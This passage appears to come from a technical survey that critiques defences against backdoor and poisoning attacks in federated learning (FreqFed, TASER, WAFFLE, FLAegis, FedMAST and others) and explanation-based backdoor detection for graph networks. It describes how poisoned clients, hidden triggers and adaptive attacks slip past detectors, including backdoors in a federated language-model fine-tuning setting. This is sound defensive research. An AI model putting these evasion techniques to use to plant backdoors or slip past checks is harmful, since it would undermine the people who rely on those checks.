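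FreqFed also withstood malicious clients that sent nearly identical models to try to form the largest cluster, even with up to 49% of clients malicious and only one class of data per client. The defence can fail once half the clients are malicious, because their cluster may then be the largest.

### Four meanings of frequency

Fereidooni and colleagues chose the low frequencies because, they write, most of the energy in a model's weights lies there and neural networks learn low frequencies before high ones. But "frequency" means something different in each reason, and backdoor researchers use the word in two other ways.

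A learned function has a low frequency if its output changes slowly as its input changes. Networks tend to fit broad trends before fine detail, which researchers call spectral bias. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) summarise experiments in which backdoors leaned towards low frequencies in this sense and converged faster than the clean task, in their paper on *ProtegoFed*, a defence for organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model. This is plausible because a backdoor maps many different inputs to a single output.

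FreqFed measures the frequencies of weights, which describe how quickly the numbers change from one position in a matrix to the next. Inputs have frequencies too. In a photograph, broad areas of colour are low-frequency and fine texture is high-frequency, and some attacks put their trigger in a chosen frequency band.

On a graph, a signal assigns a value to each node, and its frequency is low if connected nodes have similar values. One measure of this frequency is the sum of the squared differences across all edges. For three nodes in a row with the values 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and with the values 1, 3 and 2, it is 4 + 1 = 5. The sum depends on the edges, not on the order in which a file lists the nodes. FreqFed does not use this kind of frequency even in its graph experiments, where it transforms the network's weights as it would those of an image model.

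Findings about learned functions do not carry over to weights, because the same function can have weights with very different frequencies. Suppose a hidden layer has four neurons, and their weights from one input are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reordering the neurons, along with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. But if the order of the weights becomes 1, 4, 2, 3, the DCT coefficients change from (5, −2.23, 0, −0.16) to (5, −0.77, −1.00, −1.85). Leaving aside the average, the slowest wave's share of the energy falls from more than 99% to 12%.

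The claim about energy also has a gap, because the two papers Fereidooni and colleagues cite for it offer little evidence about a matrix whose rows and columns follow an arbitrary numbering of neurons. One treats the filters of an image network as small pictures, which makes sense because adjacent weights in a filter apply to adjacent pixels. The other, *Learning in the Frequency Domain*, is about the frequencies of input images.

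Later methods still use the idea. *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Anusuya and Renuka, 2026) also filters clients by the core frequency components of their weights. *ZORRO* (2025), a defence for split learning, where client and server each train part of the model, keeps almost the same triangle of coefficients. It justifies the DCT on the grounds that it packs energy into a few coefficients almost as well as the best possible transform. This is true for signals whose neighbouring values are strongly correlated, such as images. But if weights are independent with an average of zero, as they usually are before training, the expected energy is the same at every frequency, and the triangle holds only about an eighth of the total.

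### What the transform changes

The scale factors in the DCT formula make it orthonormal, which means that it rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing lengths or angles. If the matrix $C$ performs the transform, then $C^\top C$ is the identity matrix, and for any two lists $x$ and $y$

$$(Cx) \cdot (Cy) = x^\top C^\top C\, y = x \cdot y$$

Cosine distance depends only on dot products, so the DCT leaves it unchanged too. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 2, 3) have a dot product of 27 and a squared length of 30 each, which gives a distance of 1 − 27/30 = 0.10. The dot product of their DCT coefficients is 25 + 1.71 + 0 + 0.29 = 27, so the distance is again 0.10. The distance changes only when we discard coefficients. If we keep only the two slowest waves, it falls to 0.036.

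FreqFed's frequency analysis therefore affects the distances only by discarding coefficients in step 2. However, the formula printed in the FreqFed paper has different scale factors, which would shrink the coefficients with $i = 0$ or $j = 0$ compared with the rest. Code that followed the formula literally would change the distances before discarding anything and give the slowest waves less weight. That would work against the purpose of the method, so the formula may be a misprint.

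In *TASER*, a defence for drone swarms, Huang and Yang (2026) also point out that the DCT preserves geometry. They conclude that FreqFed does not significantly improve on FLAME, which clusters clients without a transform. This does not follow, because FreqFed drops about seven eighths of the coefficients before comparing clients.

In ProtegoFed, each client computes a separate gradient for every training example, applies an orthonormal DCT, keeps all the coefficients and clusters the examples. ProtegoFed found 92–100% of the poisoned examples in its main experiments. Because the DCT doesn't change the distances between examples, this result should be attributed to the gradients.

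Reordering neurons does less harm to FreqFed than the four-neuron example might suggest. The clients all start from the same global model and do not renumber its neurons, so a given position in the matrix is the same connection for every client. This justifies comparing clients' coefficients with each other, but it gives no reason to prefer the low-frequency ones. The comparison would be just as valid if the server shuffled the neurons of all the models in the same way before applying the DCT.

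The order of most hidden neurons carries no information, because neither random initialisation nor training depends on it. The low-frequency coefficients therefore behave much like projections of the weights onto arbitrary directions. Projecting a few dozen points onto thousands of random directions approximately preserves the distances between them, so FreqFed may mostly be clustering the models by their original weights. Image filters could be an exception, because their weights have a meaningful order.

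An experiment could settle this by shuffling the neurons identically for all clients, or by replacing the DCT with a random projection of the same size, and checking whether detection gets worse. Neither Fereidooni and colleagues nor Huang and Yang report such a test.

### TASER and the middle frequencies

FreqFed is based on the claim that backdoors show in the low frequencies, but Huang and Yang found them at higher frequencies. They recorded which frequencies had the most energy in the gradients of 50 clean and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. A simple attack produced differences between the two groups across the spectrum. When a stealthy attack aligned its gradients with those of the ordinary task, the malicious clients' energy was concentrated in the middle frequencies.

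They argue that a stealthy attacker has to imitate honest clients at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous changes at high ones, which leaves only the middle. The pattern may be real, but this argument doesn't explain it. An attack that aligns whole gradients doesn't treat frequencies separately, and because the cosine transform is a rotation, there is no reason to expect the attack to align one band better than another.

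TASER has no central server. Each drone exchanges data with its neighbours, after deciding which frequencies matter for its own task. It splits its training data into batches, applies the DCT to the gradient from each batch $b$, and gives each frequency $k$ the score

$$\text{score}_k = \alpha \sum_b G_{b,k}^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\Big|\sum_b G_{b,k}\Big|$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The first sum is the energy at that frequency, and the second is large when the batches agree on a direction. If two batches have coefficients of 3 and 3, the sums are 18 and 6. If they have 3 and −3, the sums are 18 and 0. The drone requests only the top-scoring frequencies from its neighbours and uses the inverse DCT to turn the combined coefficients back into an update. It never tries to decide who is malicious, so there is no cluster for attackers to take over.

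Huang and Yang tested TASER with 200 clients, 40 of them malicious, and drew ten at random in each of 100 rounds. TASER kept the attack success rate below 20% on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. It reduced clean accuracy by about 5% on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on EMNIST. The results depended heavily on the share of frequencies that each drone keeps. Keeping 10% reduced the stealthy attack's success on CIFAR-10 to about 15%, not far above chance for ten classes. Keeping 30% let some of the backdoor through, and keeping 5% badly damaged the model.

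This does not show that the middle frequencies are special. TASER discards nine tenths of each update, and dropping nine tenths of the untransformed weights, chosen by a similar score, might weaken a backdoor just as well. Huang and Yang do not make that comparison.

FreqFed also applies a two-dimensional DCT to a matrix, whereas TASER first flattens the gradient into a list, so the same pattern can be low-frequency in FreqFed and mid-frequency in TASER. For example, every row of a 64 × 64 matrix might repeat the signs +, −, −, + with equal magnitudes. The two-dimensional DCT of this matrix has one nonzero coefficient, at $i = 0$ and $j = 32$, just inside the triangle that FreqFed keeps. If the matrix is flattened row by row into 4,096 numbers, its DCT again has one nonzero coefficient, but at $k = 2{,}048$, halfway up the spectrum.

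The two papers also measure different quantities, so their findings could both be true. FreqFed compares the low-frequency parts of whole models with each other. Those parts were enough to separate clients in its experiments, but this doesn't show that the remaining coefficients contain less evidence. Huang and Yang looked at where each client's gradient had the most energy, under a different attack.

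### Tests by other groups

BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, does not include FreqFed. Its results for FLAME, the defence most similar to FreqFed, show how much a defence's performance depends on the attack. In the FreqFed paper, FLAME stopped the backdoor on all three datasets, but there a quarter of the clients were malicious and scaled up their updates. In BackFed, 10% of clients were malicious and did not scale their updates. Against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught only 11.5% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded more often than with plain averaging, with average success rates of 84.2% and 58.2% respectively at the end of the attack.

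The best detector in that test was Multi-Krum, which caught 83% of malicious updates and limited the attack's success rate to 12.2%. However, Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not know. Krum, which keeps a single update, limited the same trigger to 5.1%, but the success rate was 75.8% when all the attackers took part in one round with scaled updates. Krum favours updates that are close to others, and the scaled updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones. Any defence that looks for a tight group of updates is vulnerable to the same problem.

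None of the six detectors reduced the success rate of IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, below 100%. BackdoorIndicator held A3FL, another such attack, to 17.2% in Dao and colleagues' table, although they write that optimised triggers defeat every detector. But on FEMNIST, which groups handwriting by writer, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of updates in rounds without any attacker, and FLAME rejected 39.3%. Robust learning rate, a defence that changes the averaging rule, held most backdoors on FEMNIST below 1% but reduced clean accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%.

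Other groups have retested FreqFed, and Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results. Their paper introduces *TrojanDam*, a defence that trains the global model on unrelated images so that a backdoor has less unused capacity to exploit. They attacked CIFAR-10 models for up to 600 rounds, beginning early in training. With one malicious client, the final attack success rate under FreqFed ranged from 26.5% to 96.8% across fourteen attacks. In four of them, it was higher than with no filter.

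Duration seems to be a large part of the problem. In one of these long attacks, FreqFed caught about 80% of malicious updates during the first 100 rounds, but a smaller share after that. Dai and colleagues explain that the missed updates gradually changed the global model, making later poisoned models harder to tell from honest ones. In another test, 40% of clients were malicious and each contributed part of a trigger. FreqFed caught around 90% of their updates for roughly 300 rounds, yet the backdoor's success rate reached 60% in that time and eventually 92%.

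The results also varied with the network and the number of attackers. FreqFed reduced one backdoor's success rate from 68.2% to 0% on a ResNet34 network, but only from 92.8% to 53.6% on VGG16. It worked better against another attack when more clients were malicious. That attack's success rate was 50.9% when 20% of clients were malicious and 12.9% when 40% were. Perhaps several similar malicious models form their own cluster, while a lone one is more easily absorbed into the honest cluster. On strongly skewed data, clean accuracy was 84–85% with FreqFed and about 88% without a filter, which suggests FreqFed was again excluding honest clients with unusual data.

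FreqFed did better than FLAME against ten of the fourteen single-client attacks. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the DCT. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) compared their detection accuracy directly, using Trim, an attack that tries to degrade the model. FreqFed was more accurate in every setting, scoring 80–89% to FLAME's 57–83%. Both comparisons count against Huang and Yang's view that the two methods are practically equivalent, though Trim does not plant a backdoor.

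In Huang and Yang's tests, FreqFed was fairly effective, but whenever it chose a cluster with many attackers, the attack success rate jumped in the next round. Such rounds are hard to avoid in their set-up. With 40 malicious clients among 200, a random draw of ten includes at least five malicious ones in about three of every 100 rounds.

Zhao and colleagues tested FreqFed in a case it was not designed for, in which each of 25 organisations had question-and-answer data with 10% of the examples poisoned. This could happen if they all collected text from the same untrustworthy users. The attack success rate was at least 93% in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Every organisation's model carried the backdoor, so the largest cluster was poisoned too.

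## Wavelet and Fourier descriptions of clients

A cosine wave runs the full length of a signal, so changing one number changes every coefficient of the signal's DCT. A wavelet covers only part of the signal, which should make a small local change, such as a patch of altered pixels, easier to find. WAFFLE, a detector that screens clients before training starts, uses wavelets to describe their data. In its published tests, it detected many clients with noisy or blurred images, but none of those clients carried a backdoor.

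### The Haar transform

The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, splits a list into pairs and replaces each pair with its average and half its difference (first number minus second). It then does the same to the averages, and continues until only one average is left. For the list 4, 6, 10, 12, 8, 6, 5, 5, the steps are:

| Step | Averages | Half-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 11, 7, 5 | −1, −1, 1, 0 |
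| 2 | 8, 6 | −3, 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |

The eight Haar coefficients are the last average, 7, and the seven half-differences: 1, then −3 and 1, then −1, −1, 1 and 0.

If the third number rises from 10 to 18, the coefficients become 8, then 2, then −5 and 1, then −1, 3, 1 and 0. Only four have changed: the overall average and the one half-difference at each step that covers the third position. The same edit changes all eight DCT coefficients, by between 0.78 and 3.92. The gap widens as the list gets longer, so changing one number in a list of 1,024 affects 11 Haar coefficients but all 1,024 DCT coefficients.

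A detector that checks coefficients one at a time could benefit from this. When the Haar transform is rescaled to be orthonormal, a single coefficient holds half the energy of the edit above, whereas the largest cosine coefficient holds 24%. The original list is better still, since it holds the whole edit in one number. Wavelets are most useful when the size of the trigger is unknown. For example, raising the first four numbers by 8 each changes only two Haar coefficients.

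An orthonormal Haar transform preserves distances, as the DCT does, so a detector that compares clients by the distance between all their coefficients gains nothing from the transform. The case for wavelets is also stronger for images than for client updates, because locality matters only where neighbouring values are related, as they are for pixels but usually not for neurons.

### The wavelet scattering transform

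Haar coefficients depend on exactly where a pattern falls. The list 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 has no nonzero half-differences in the first step, but moving the pattern one place to the right produces −4 and 4. An honest client whose camera points slightly to one side could therefore look unusual. The wavelet scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, removes much of this dependence on position:

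1. Slide a wavelet along the signal and record its response at every position.
2. Take the absolute value of each response.
3. Average the absolute values over a window of width $2^J$.
4. Apply a second wavelet to the absolute values from step 2, then take absolute values and average again.

Suppose the wavelet is a half-difference between neighbours and the list wraps around at the ends. The pattern above then produces one response of 4, one of −4 and six zeros in either position, so the average absolute value is 1. Without step 2, the positive and negative responses would cancel out. Averaging discards how the responses were arranged, and step 4 recovers some of that information.

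For a signal $x$, wavelets $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, and an averaging filter $\phi_J$, the first- and second-order coefficients are

$$S_1 = |x \star \psi_1| \star \phi_J, \qquad S_2 = \big||x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2\big| \star \phi_J$$

where $\star$ means sliding one function along the other. In practice there are many wavelets, at several scales and orientations.

*RIPPLE in Still Water* (Licciardi, 2026) gives three bounds on how much this description can change. Two signals' descriptions are never further apart than the signals themselves. Shifting a signal by a distance $v$ changes its description by at most a constant times $|v|/2^J$, relative to the signal's size. A smooth deformation changes it by at most a constant times the largest local stretch, so a 1% stretch has a small effect. Fourier magnitudes lack this last property. Stretching a wave of 100 cycles by 1% leaves about 99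 cycles in the same space, which moves its energy to a different coefficient.

This stability should reduce false alarms, but it can also hide a trigger. If a trigger barely changes an image, the first bound guarantees that it barely changes the description either.

### How WAFFLE describes a client

Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, proposed WAFFLE for networks of cheap devices whose sensors may be faulty or compromised. Before the first round of training, each client applies principal component analysis to its own data. This finds the directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ in which the data vary most, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. The client then combines the directions into one vector the size of a single image:

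$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\, v_i$$

Finally, the client applies either the scattering transform or the Fourier transform to $\hat{x}$, takes magnitudes, and sends the result to the server. Licciardi and colleagues report that the scattering description contains 16 numbers, and each client sends it only once. By contrast, a client sends a model update every time it takes part, and each update can contain millions of numbers.

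The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same variation. When two directions are combined with weights 0.6 and 0.4, flipping the sign of one gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.38. An implementation therefore needs a rule for choosing signs, or two clients with identical data could send different descriptions.

The server trains its detector on public data similar to the clients' data, such as colour images of the same size. The abstract calls this dataset distilled, meaning condensed into a small set of examples. In every pass, the server creates a new set of simulated clients, half with clean data and half with data that is blurred or noisy to varying degrees. It computes their descriptions as real clients would, and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. When the real descriptions arrive, the server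 excludes every client that this network labels malicious. The detector learns to recognise particular kinds of damage, whereas FreqFed looks for clients that differ from the majority.

### Scattering against Fourier

The main experiments had 100 clients, some with blurred images and some with noisy ones. The table gives precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) and then recall (the share of malicious clients that were flagged), both as percentages. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

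| Dataset | Malicious clients | Fourier | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 59.9 / 69.1 | 96.3 / 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69.1 / 96.1 | 97.6 / 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 40.5 / 89.7 | 93.1 / 75.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 94.2 / 70.7 | 100 / 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.2 / 95.7 | 100 / 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 88.2 / 88.4 | 100 / 68.3 |

The scattering version rarely flagged an honest client. The Fourier version caught more malicious clients, but on CIFAR-100, with 40% of clients malicious, its precision was 40.5%, barely above the 40% expected from flagging clients at random. Judging by its figures, it flagged about 89 of the 100 clients, including 53 of the 60 honest ones.

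With 40% malicious clients, scattering achieved higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than the Fourier version. With 90%, the Fourier version scored higher on all three datasets, although Licciardi and colleagues write that scattering consistently achieves higher F1 scores. F1 is a poor guide with 90% malicious clients, because flagging every client as malicious would score 94.7%, more than either version achieved.

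The paper also describes WAFFLE as effective when a large majority of clients are malicious. The scattering version's perfect precision with 90% malicious clients is impressive, since a majority-based filter would probably have removed the honest ones. But on Fashion-MNIST, it would leave about 46 malicious clients alongside the 10 honest ones. Even on CIFAR-10, its best dataset, malicious clients would outnumber honest ones by about 15 to 10.

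Filtering clients with scattering improved the trained model's accuracy only slightly, because the attacks did little damage. With plain averaging and no detector, accuracy was 73.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on CIFAR-100. Scattering raised these figures to 74.9%, 49.6% and 16.5%, compared with 75.5%, 50.3% and 17.0% when no client was malicious. The error bars overlap for all three gains. The Fourier version reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.6%, presumably because it excluded most of the honest clients.

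### Which bad clients WAFFLE has faced

Besides noise and blur, Licciardi and colleagues tested images with half their pixels blacked out in small random blocks, and report almost perfect detection by the scattering version. If they trained the detector only on noise and blur, as their procedure describes, it generalised well to a different kind of damage. In a text experiment, 40% of clients shuffled their numerical word representations and added noise. WAFFLE flagged no honest clients and caught about 57% of the malicious ones, judging from its F1 score of 0.73.

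None of these clients had a backdoor, and the paper leaves backdoors to future work. It mentions clients with unrepresentative data as another motivation but does not test them either. The honest clients had almost identical mixes of classes (a Dirichlet α of 1,000), and every bad client had corrupted inputs.

Licciardi and colleagues justify the near-IID data by saying that class imbalance does not affect WAFFLE. A later method by the same lead author, RIPPLE, gives a reason to doubt this. RIPPLE groups clients with similar data so that each group can train its own model. It uses nearly the same client description as WAFFLE, with the client's average image added, and trains a network to estimate each client's mix of classes from it. On non-IID CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.4% with one shared model to 64.9% with RIPPLE's best version. If the description carries information about the mix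 of classes, a detector trained on it could mistake an honest client with unusual classes for a malicious one.

A backdoor would also be much fainter than the damage in WAFFLE's tests. If a colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. A trigger that adds 0.5 to 27 of those values in a tenth of the images contributes about 0.1 × 0.9 × 27 × 0.25 = 0.61, or 0.3% of the total. The weakest noise used to train WAFFLE's detector, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would add 768 if every image had it. Even if the images were first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, that noise would add 25% to their variance. A change of 0.3% could easily fail to show up in a few principal directions summarised in 16 numbers.

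There is little evidence that wavelets help defend against backdoors. WAFFLE and RIPPLE both transform the clients' data, not their updates or graphs, and neither was tested on a backdoor.

### Clients that lie about their data

WAFFLE's main security problem is that each client computes its own description, and a stronger description would not solve this. The server never sees the data, so it cannot verify the description. A malicious client can compute the description from clean data, pass the check, and then train on poisoned data. Since WAFFLE runs only once, a client could also be honest during the check and become malicious later.

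This makes WAFFLE better suited to faults than to attacks. A scratched lens or a badly calibrated sensor damages the data, but the device still runs the software as intended and describes the damaged data accurately. To stop a dishonest client, the server would need proof, perhaps from trusted hardware, that the description came from the data used in training, which WAFFLE does not provide.

Updates are harder for a client to falsify because the server inspects the same update that enters the global model. A client can still disguise a harmful update, but it cannot submit a separate, harmless one for inspection.

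### FLAegis and the most common weight

Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, examine the weights that clients send, and use a Fourier transform only after removing suspects. The server does the following in each round:

1. It writes each client's weights as one long list, divides the range of values into 45 equal bands, and replaces each weight with a symbol for its band.
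2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of coded lists.
3. It clusters the clients by similarity. If it finds more than one cluster, it divides the clients into two groups and drops the smaller.
4. For each weight separately, it collects the remaining clients' values, uses a fast Fourier transform to estimate how densely they are distributed, and picks the value at the peak.

Step 4 uses "frequency" in yet another sense, to mean how often a value occurs. If six clients send 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.90 and 0.91 for one weight, their mean is 0.635, but their distribution peaks near 0.50. The transform runs across clients, so the order of the neurons does not matter.

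The coding in step 1 amplifies some small differences and erases others, although Mármol Campos and colleagues say only that it amplifies them. If weights range from −0.45 to 0.45, each band is 0.02 wide. A change from 0.011 to 0.029 stays inside one band and disappears, while a change from 0.029 to 0.031 crosses a boundary and counts as a full step.

The experiments used 50 clients from FEMNIST, so the data were non-IID. All six attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and none planted a backdoor:

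- Label flipping trains on false labels.
- LIE adds a small shift scaled to the natural spread of the updates.
- STATOPT pushes the model in the opposite direction from ordinary training.
- Min-max and min-sum move as far from normal as they can while staying within set distances of other updates.
- Mimic makes every malicious client copy one unusual honest client.

The table gives the share of clients that FLAegis classified correctly and the accuracy of the final model with and without the Fourier step. All figures are percentages.

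| Attack | Correct, 10% malicious | Correct, 40% malicious | Model accuracy, 40% malicious | Same, with plain averaging in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 100 | 100 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| LIE | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| STATOPT | 100 | 100 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| Min-max | 72.6 | 97.2 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Min-sum | 72.5 | 99.4 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| Mimic | 94.2 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 59.2 |

With 10% of clients malicious, FLAegis was less accurate against min-max and min-sum than a detector that never flagged anyone, which would be right 90% of the time. Perhaps the few attackers were too close to the honest clients to form their own cluster, and the algorithm split the honest clients instead. In six runs without malicious clients, it also rejected 18–24% of the honest clients.

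The Fourier step matters most when detection fails. It raised accuracy from 59.2% to 81.5% against the mimic attack, but lowered accuracy by about a percentage point when detection was nearly perfect. The coding step also had mixed effects. With 40% malicious clients, removing it reduced accuracy under the min-max attack from 82.5% to 77.5%, but raised detection under the mimic attack from 82.2% to 100%.

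These results are weak evidence about backdoors, because label flipping trains the model on many wrong labels and so moves its weights a long way, whereas a backdoored update can look ordinary. The peak in step 4 may limit the influence of a minority of backdoored clients if honest weights cluster tightly. On strongly non-IID data, honest weights may be more spread out, and the peak could then fall at a value that several coordinated attackers share.

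### Triggers in chosen wavelet bands

Attackers can also use wavelets. WaveAttack and WPDA, two backdoor attacks on image classifiers, put their triggers in chosen wavelet bands. A detector that examines only one band can miss such a trigger.

One step of the two-dimensional Haar transform turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four coefficients: an average, a difference between columns, a difference between rows, and a diagonal difference. Suppose a trigger adds 1 to the top-left and bottom-right pixels and subtracts 1 from the other two. Only the diagonal coefficient changes, so a detector that relies on averages or a blurred copy of the image would miss the trigger.

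Checking every band closes this gap but causes more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images in each band, and the errors are independent across bands, it flags 19% of clean images with four bands and 56% with sixteen. Raising the thresholds to compensate makes the detector miss fainter triggers. A detector trained on simulated attacks, as WAFFLE is, would also need examples of triggers in every band.

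A federated server receives model updates and never sees the images. The frequency band that holds a trigger in an image does not determine which frequencies the trigger changes in the weights, so an attack like WaveAttack might or might not evade FreqFed. Chironex is more directly relevant because it disguises the updates themselves. If the server checks only one property of an update, such as its size or a frequency band, the attacker has only that property to disguise. Checking several makes the attacker's task harder, particularly if disguising one makes another more visible.

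### Spectral defences without frequencies

Some defences that combine properties call one of them "spectral", which can refer either to frequencies or to the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and its singular values give the sizes of those patterns. Reordering the neurons rearranges the patterns but leaves the singular values unchanged, so measures based on singular values avoid the main objection to applying a DCT to weights.

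*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) uses "spectral" to refer to eigenvalues in describing FeRA, its representative-attention defence. One of FeRA's two filters flags clients with an inflated spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. The term "attention" is also misleading, because it refers to weighted measures of variance, not to the attention layers of a language model.

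FeRA's other filter looks for clients with unusually low variation instead of the usual outliers. The server uses 64 images, which need not resemble the clients' data, to compare the internal representations of the clients' models. Obioma and colleagues argue that these representations vary less in a malicious model than in an honest one, because a backdoor must work reliably round after round. The filter flags clients that combine low variance with low scores for directional attention and high similarity to one another. Requiring all three signs may protect honest clients whose representations vary little because their data is uniform. Across tests with different non-IID settings, FeRA held the average attack success rate to about 1.67%.

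FedMAST, the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, also uses singular values. For a layer's update with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it computes the largest one's share of the total and the entropy of all the shares:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \quad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give $R$ = 0.6 and $H$ = 1.09, while a more even set, 3, 3, 2 and 2, gives $R$ = 0.3 and $H$ = 1.37. FedMAST compares each client's $R$ and $H$ with those of the other clients in the round and gives a higher score to updates that are more even than usual. To pick up small deviations that persist, it then keeps a running average for each client, weighting the old average by 0.7 and the new score by 0.3. The average of a client that scores 1 every time stays at 1, while that of a client that alternates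 between 1 and −1 settles between −0.18 and 0.18.

This signal flagged 89% of the malicious updates from LGA, an attack that aligns its update with honest ones layer by layer. None of FedMAST's other signals flagged more than 1.8%, and removing this one raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%. Against 3DFed, which coordinates several malicious clients, the structural and historical signals flagged every malicious update, while the singular values flagged none.

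The threshold for the running average probably contributes to FedMAST's high rate of false alarms. It is the 85th percentile of clients' scores, with a minimum of 0.5, so up to 15% of clients can exceed it even when all are honest. FedMAST's main experiments also started with a record of 50 rounds known to be free of attacks, which a real server might not have.

An adaptive attack designed to evade FedMAST's structural measures had a success rate of about 1%. It matched the size and direction of honest updates but did not optimise against the running record of singular values, so it is unknown whether FedMAST would resist an attack that did.

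## Scoring training graphs by their explanations

A defender who has the training graphs can use an explanation method to find each graph's explanatory subgraph, the part most responsible for the model's prediction. If that part is a trigger, the explanation should look different from a clean graph's. Three detectors use this idea, and their published tests cover only graph classification.

### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

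GNNExplainer, the best-known explanation method for graph networks, comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and leaves the model's weights alone. A graph with 20 edges has more than a million subsets of edges, too many to try one by one. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

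$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum \sigma(M) \;+\; \lambda_2\, H\big(\sigma(M)\big)$$

$A$ is the matrix of edges, $X$ holds the node features, and $M$ holds one number per edge, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The first term is small when the model still predicts $y$ from the weakened graph. The second penalises large explanations. The third is an entropy that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, since a weight of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and a weight of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06.

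Suppose the size penalty is 0.02 per edge. If deleting an edge lowers the probability of $y$ from 0.98 to 0.97, the first term rises by 0.01, so the edge isn't worth keeping. If deleting it lowers the probability to 0.60, the term rises by 0.49 and the edge stays.

GNNExplainer learns a second mask over node features in the same way. A feature can matter even when its value is zero, so the method replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of zeros. At the end, it discards edges with low weights. In node classification, the remaining edges usually form one connected piece around the target node. In graph classification, they can form several pieces because the readout combines all the nodes.

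### Fidelity and infidelity

Two numbers measure how much a prediction depends on its explanatory subgraph. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the subgraph is removed, and infidelity is the drop when everything else is removed. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, subtract infidelity from fidelity to get an explainability score. The table shows this calculation for two invented graphs.

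| Graph | Whole graph | Without subgraph | Subgraph alone | Fidelity | Infidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

The probability for the whole graph cancels out. The score is simply the model's confidence on the subgraph alone minus its confidence on the rest. (A counterfactual explanation, the kind DMGNN uses, instead looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.)

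All three detectors assume that a backdoored model relies on a small, simple pattern when the trigger is present, and on many scattered features when it is absent. Jiang and Li compare clean graphs to photographs of cats, which are still recognisable with the ears covered. The assumption can fail if the trigger's influence is spread out, or if the model relies on only a small part of a clean graph.

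### Cutting the explanation out of incoming graphs

Jiang and Li do not search the training data. Their defence sits in front of a model that may already have a backdoor and checks each graph as it arrives:

1. Score every edge with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the prediction's sensitivity to the edge as its weight rises from zero to one.
2. Mark the highest-scoring edges as the explanatory subgraph, and compute the explainability score.
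3. Compare this with the highest score in a small set of clean graphs.
4. If the new graph scores at least as high, delete the marked edges and classify what is left.

The defender doesn't know the trigger's size, so in step 2 they have to guess how many edges to mark. Jiang and Li use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the edge scores divided by their mean, as the share of edges to leave unmarked. In a graph of ten edges where two trigger edges score 0.9 and the others 0.3, the coefficient is 0.57, so the method marks about four edges, including both trigger edges and two legitimate ones. If eight trigger edges score 0.9 and the other two edges score 0.3, the coefficient is 0.31 and the method marks about seven, which leaves one trigger edge in place.

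This rule could make the clean graphs that the premise describes score like poisoned ones. If importance is spread evenly, the coefficient is close to zero and the method marks nearly every edge. Keeping only the marked edges then barely changes the prediction, so infidelity is near zero, while removing them could change the prediction completely. Jiang and Li's scores separated clean from poisoned graphs well, so integrated gradients may rarely produce such even importance values.

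The threshold is also sensitive to outliers. With 50 clean graphs from the same source, a new clean graph has about a 1 in 51 chance of scoring above all of them, which is an acceptably low false alarm rate. But one unusual graph among the 50 can raise the threshold enough that the defence misses triggers.

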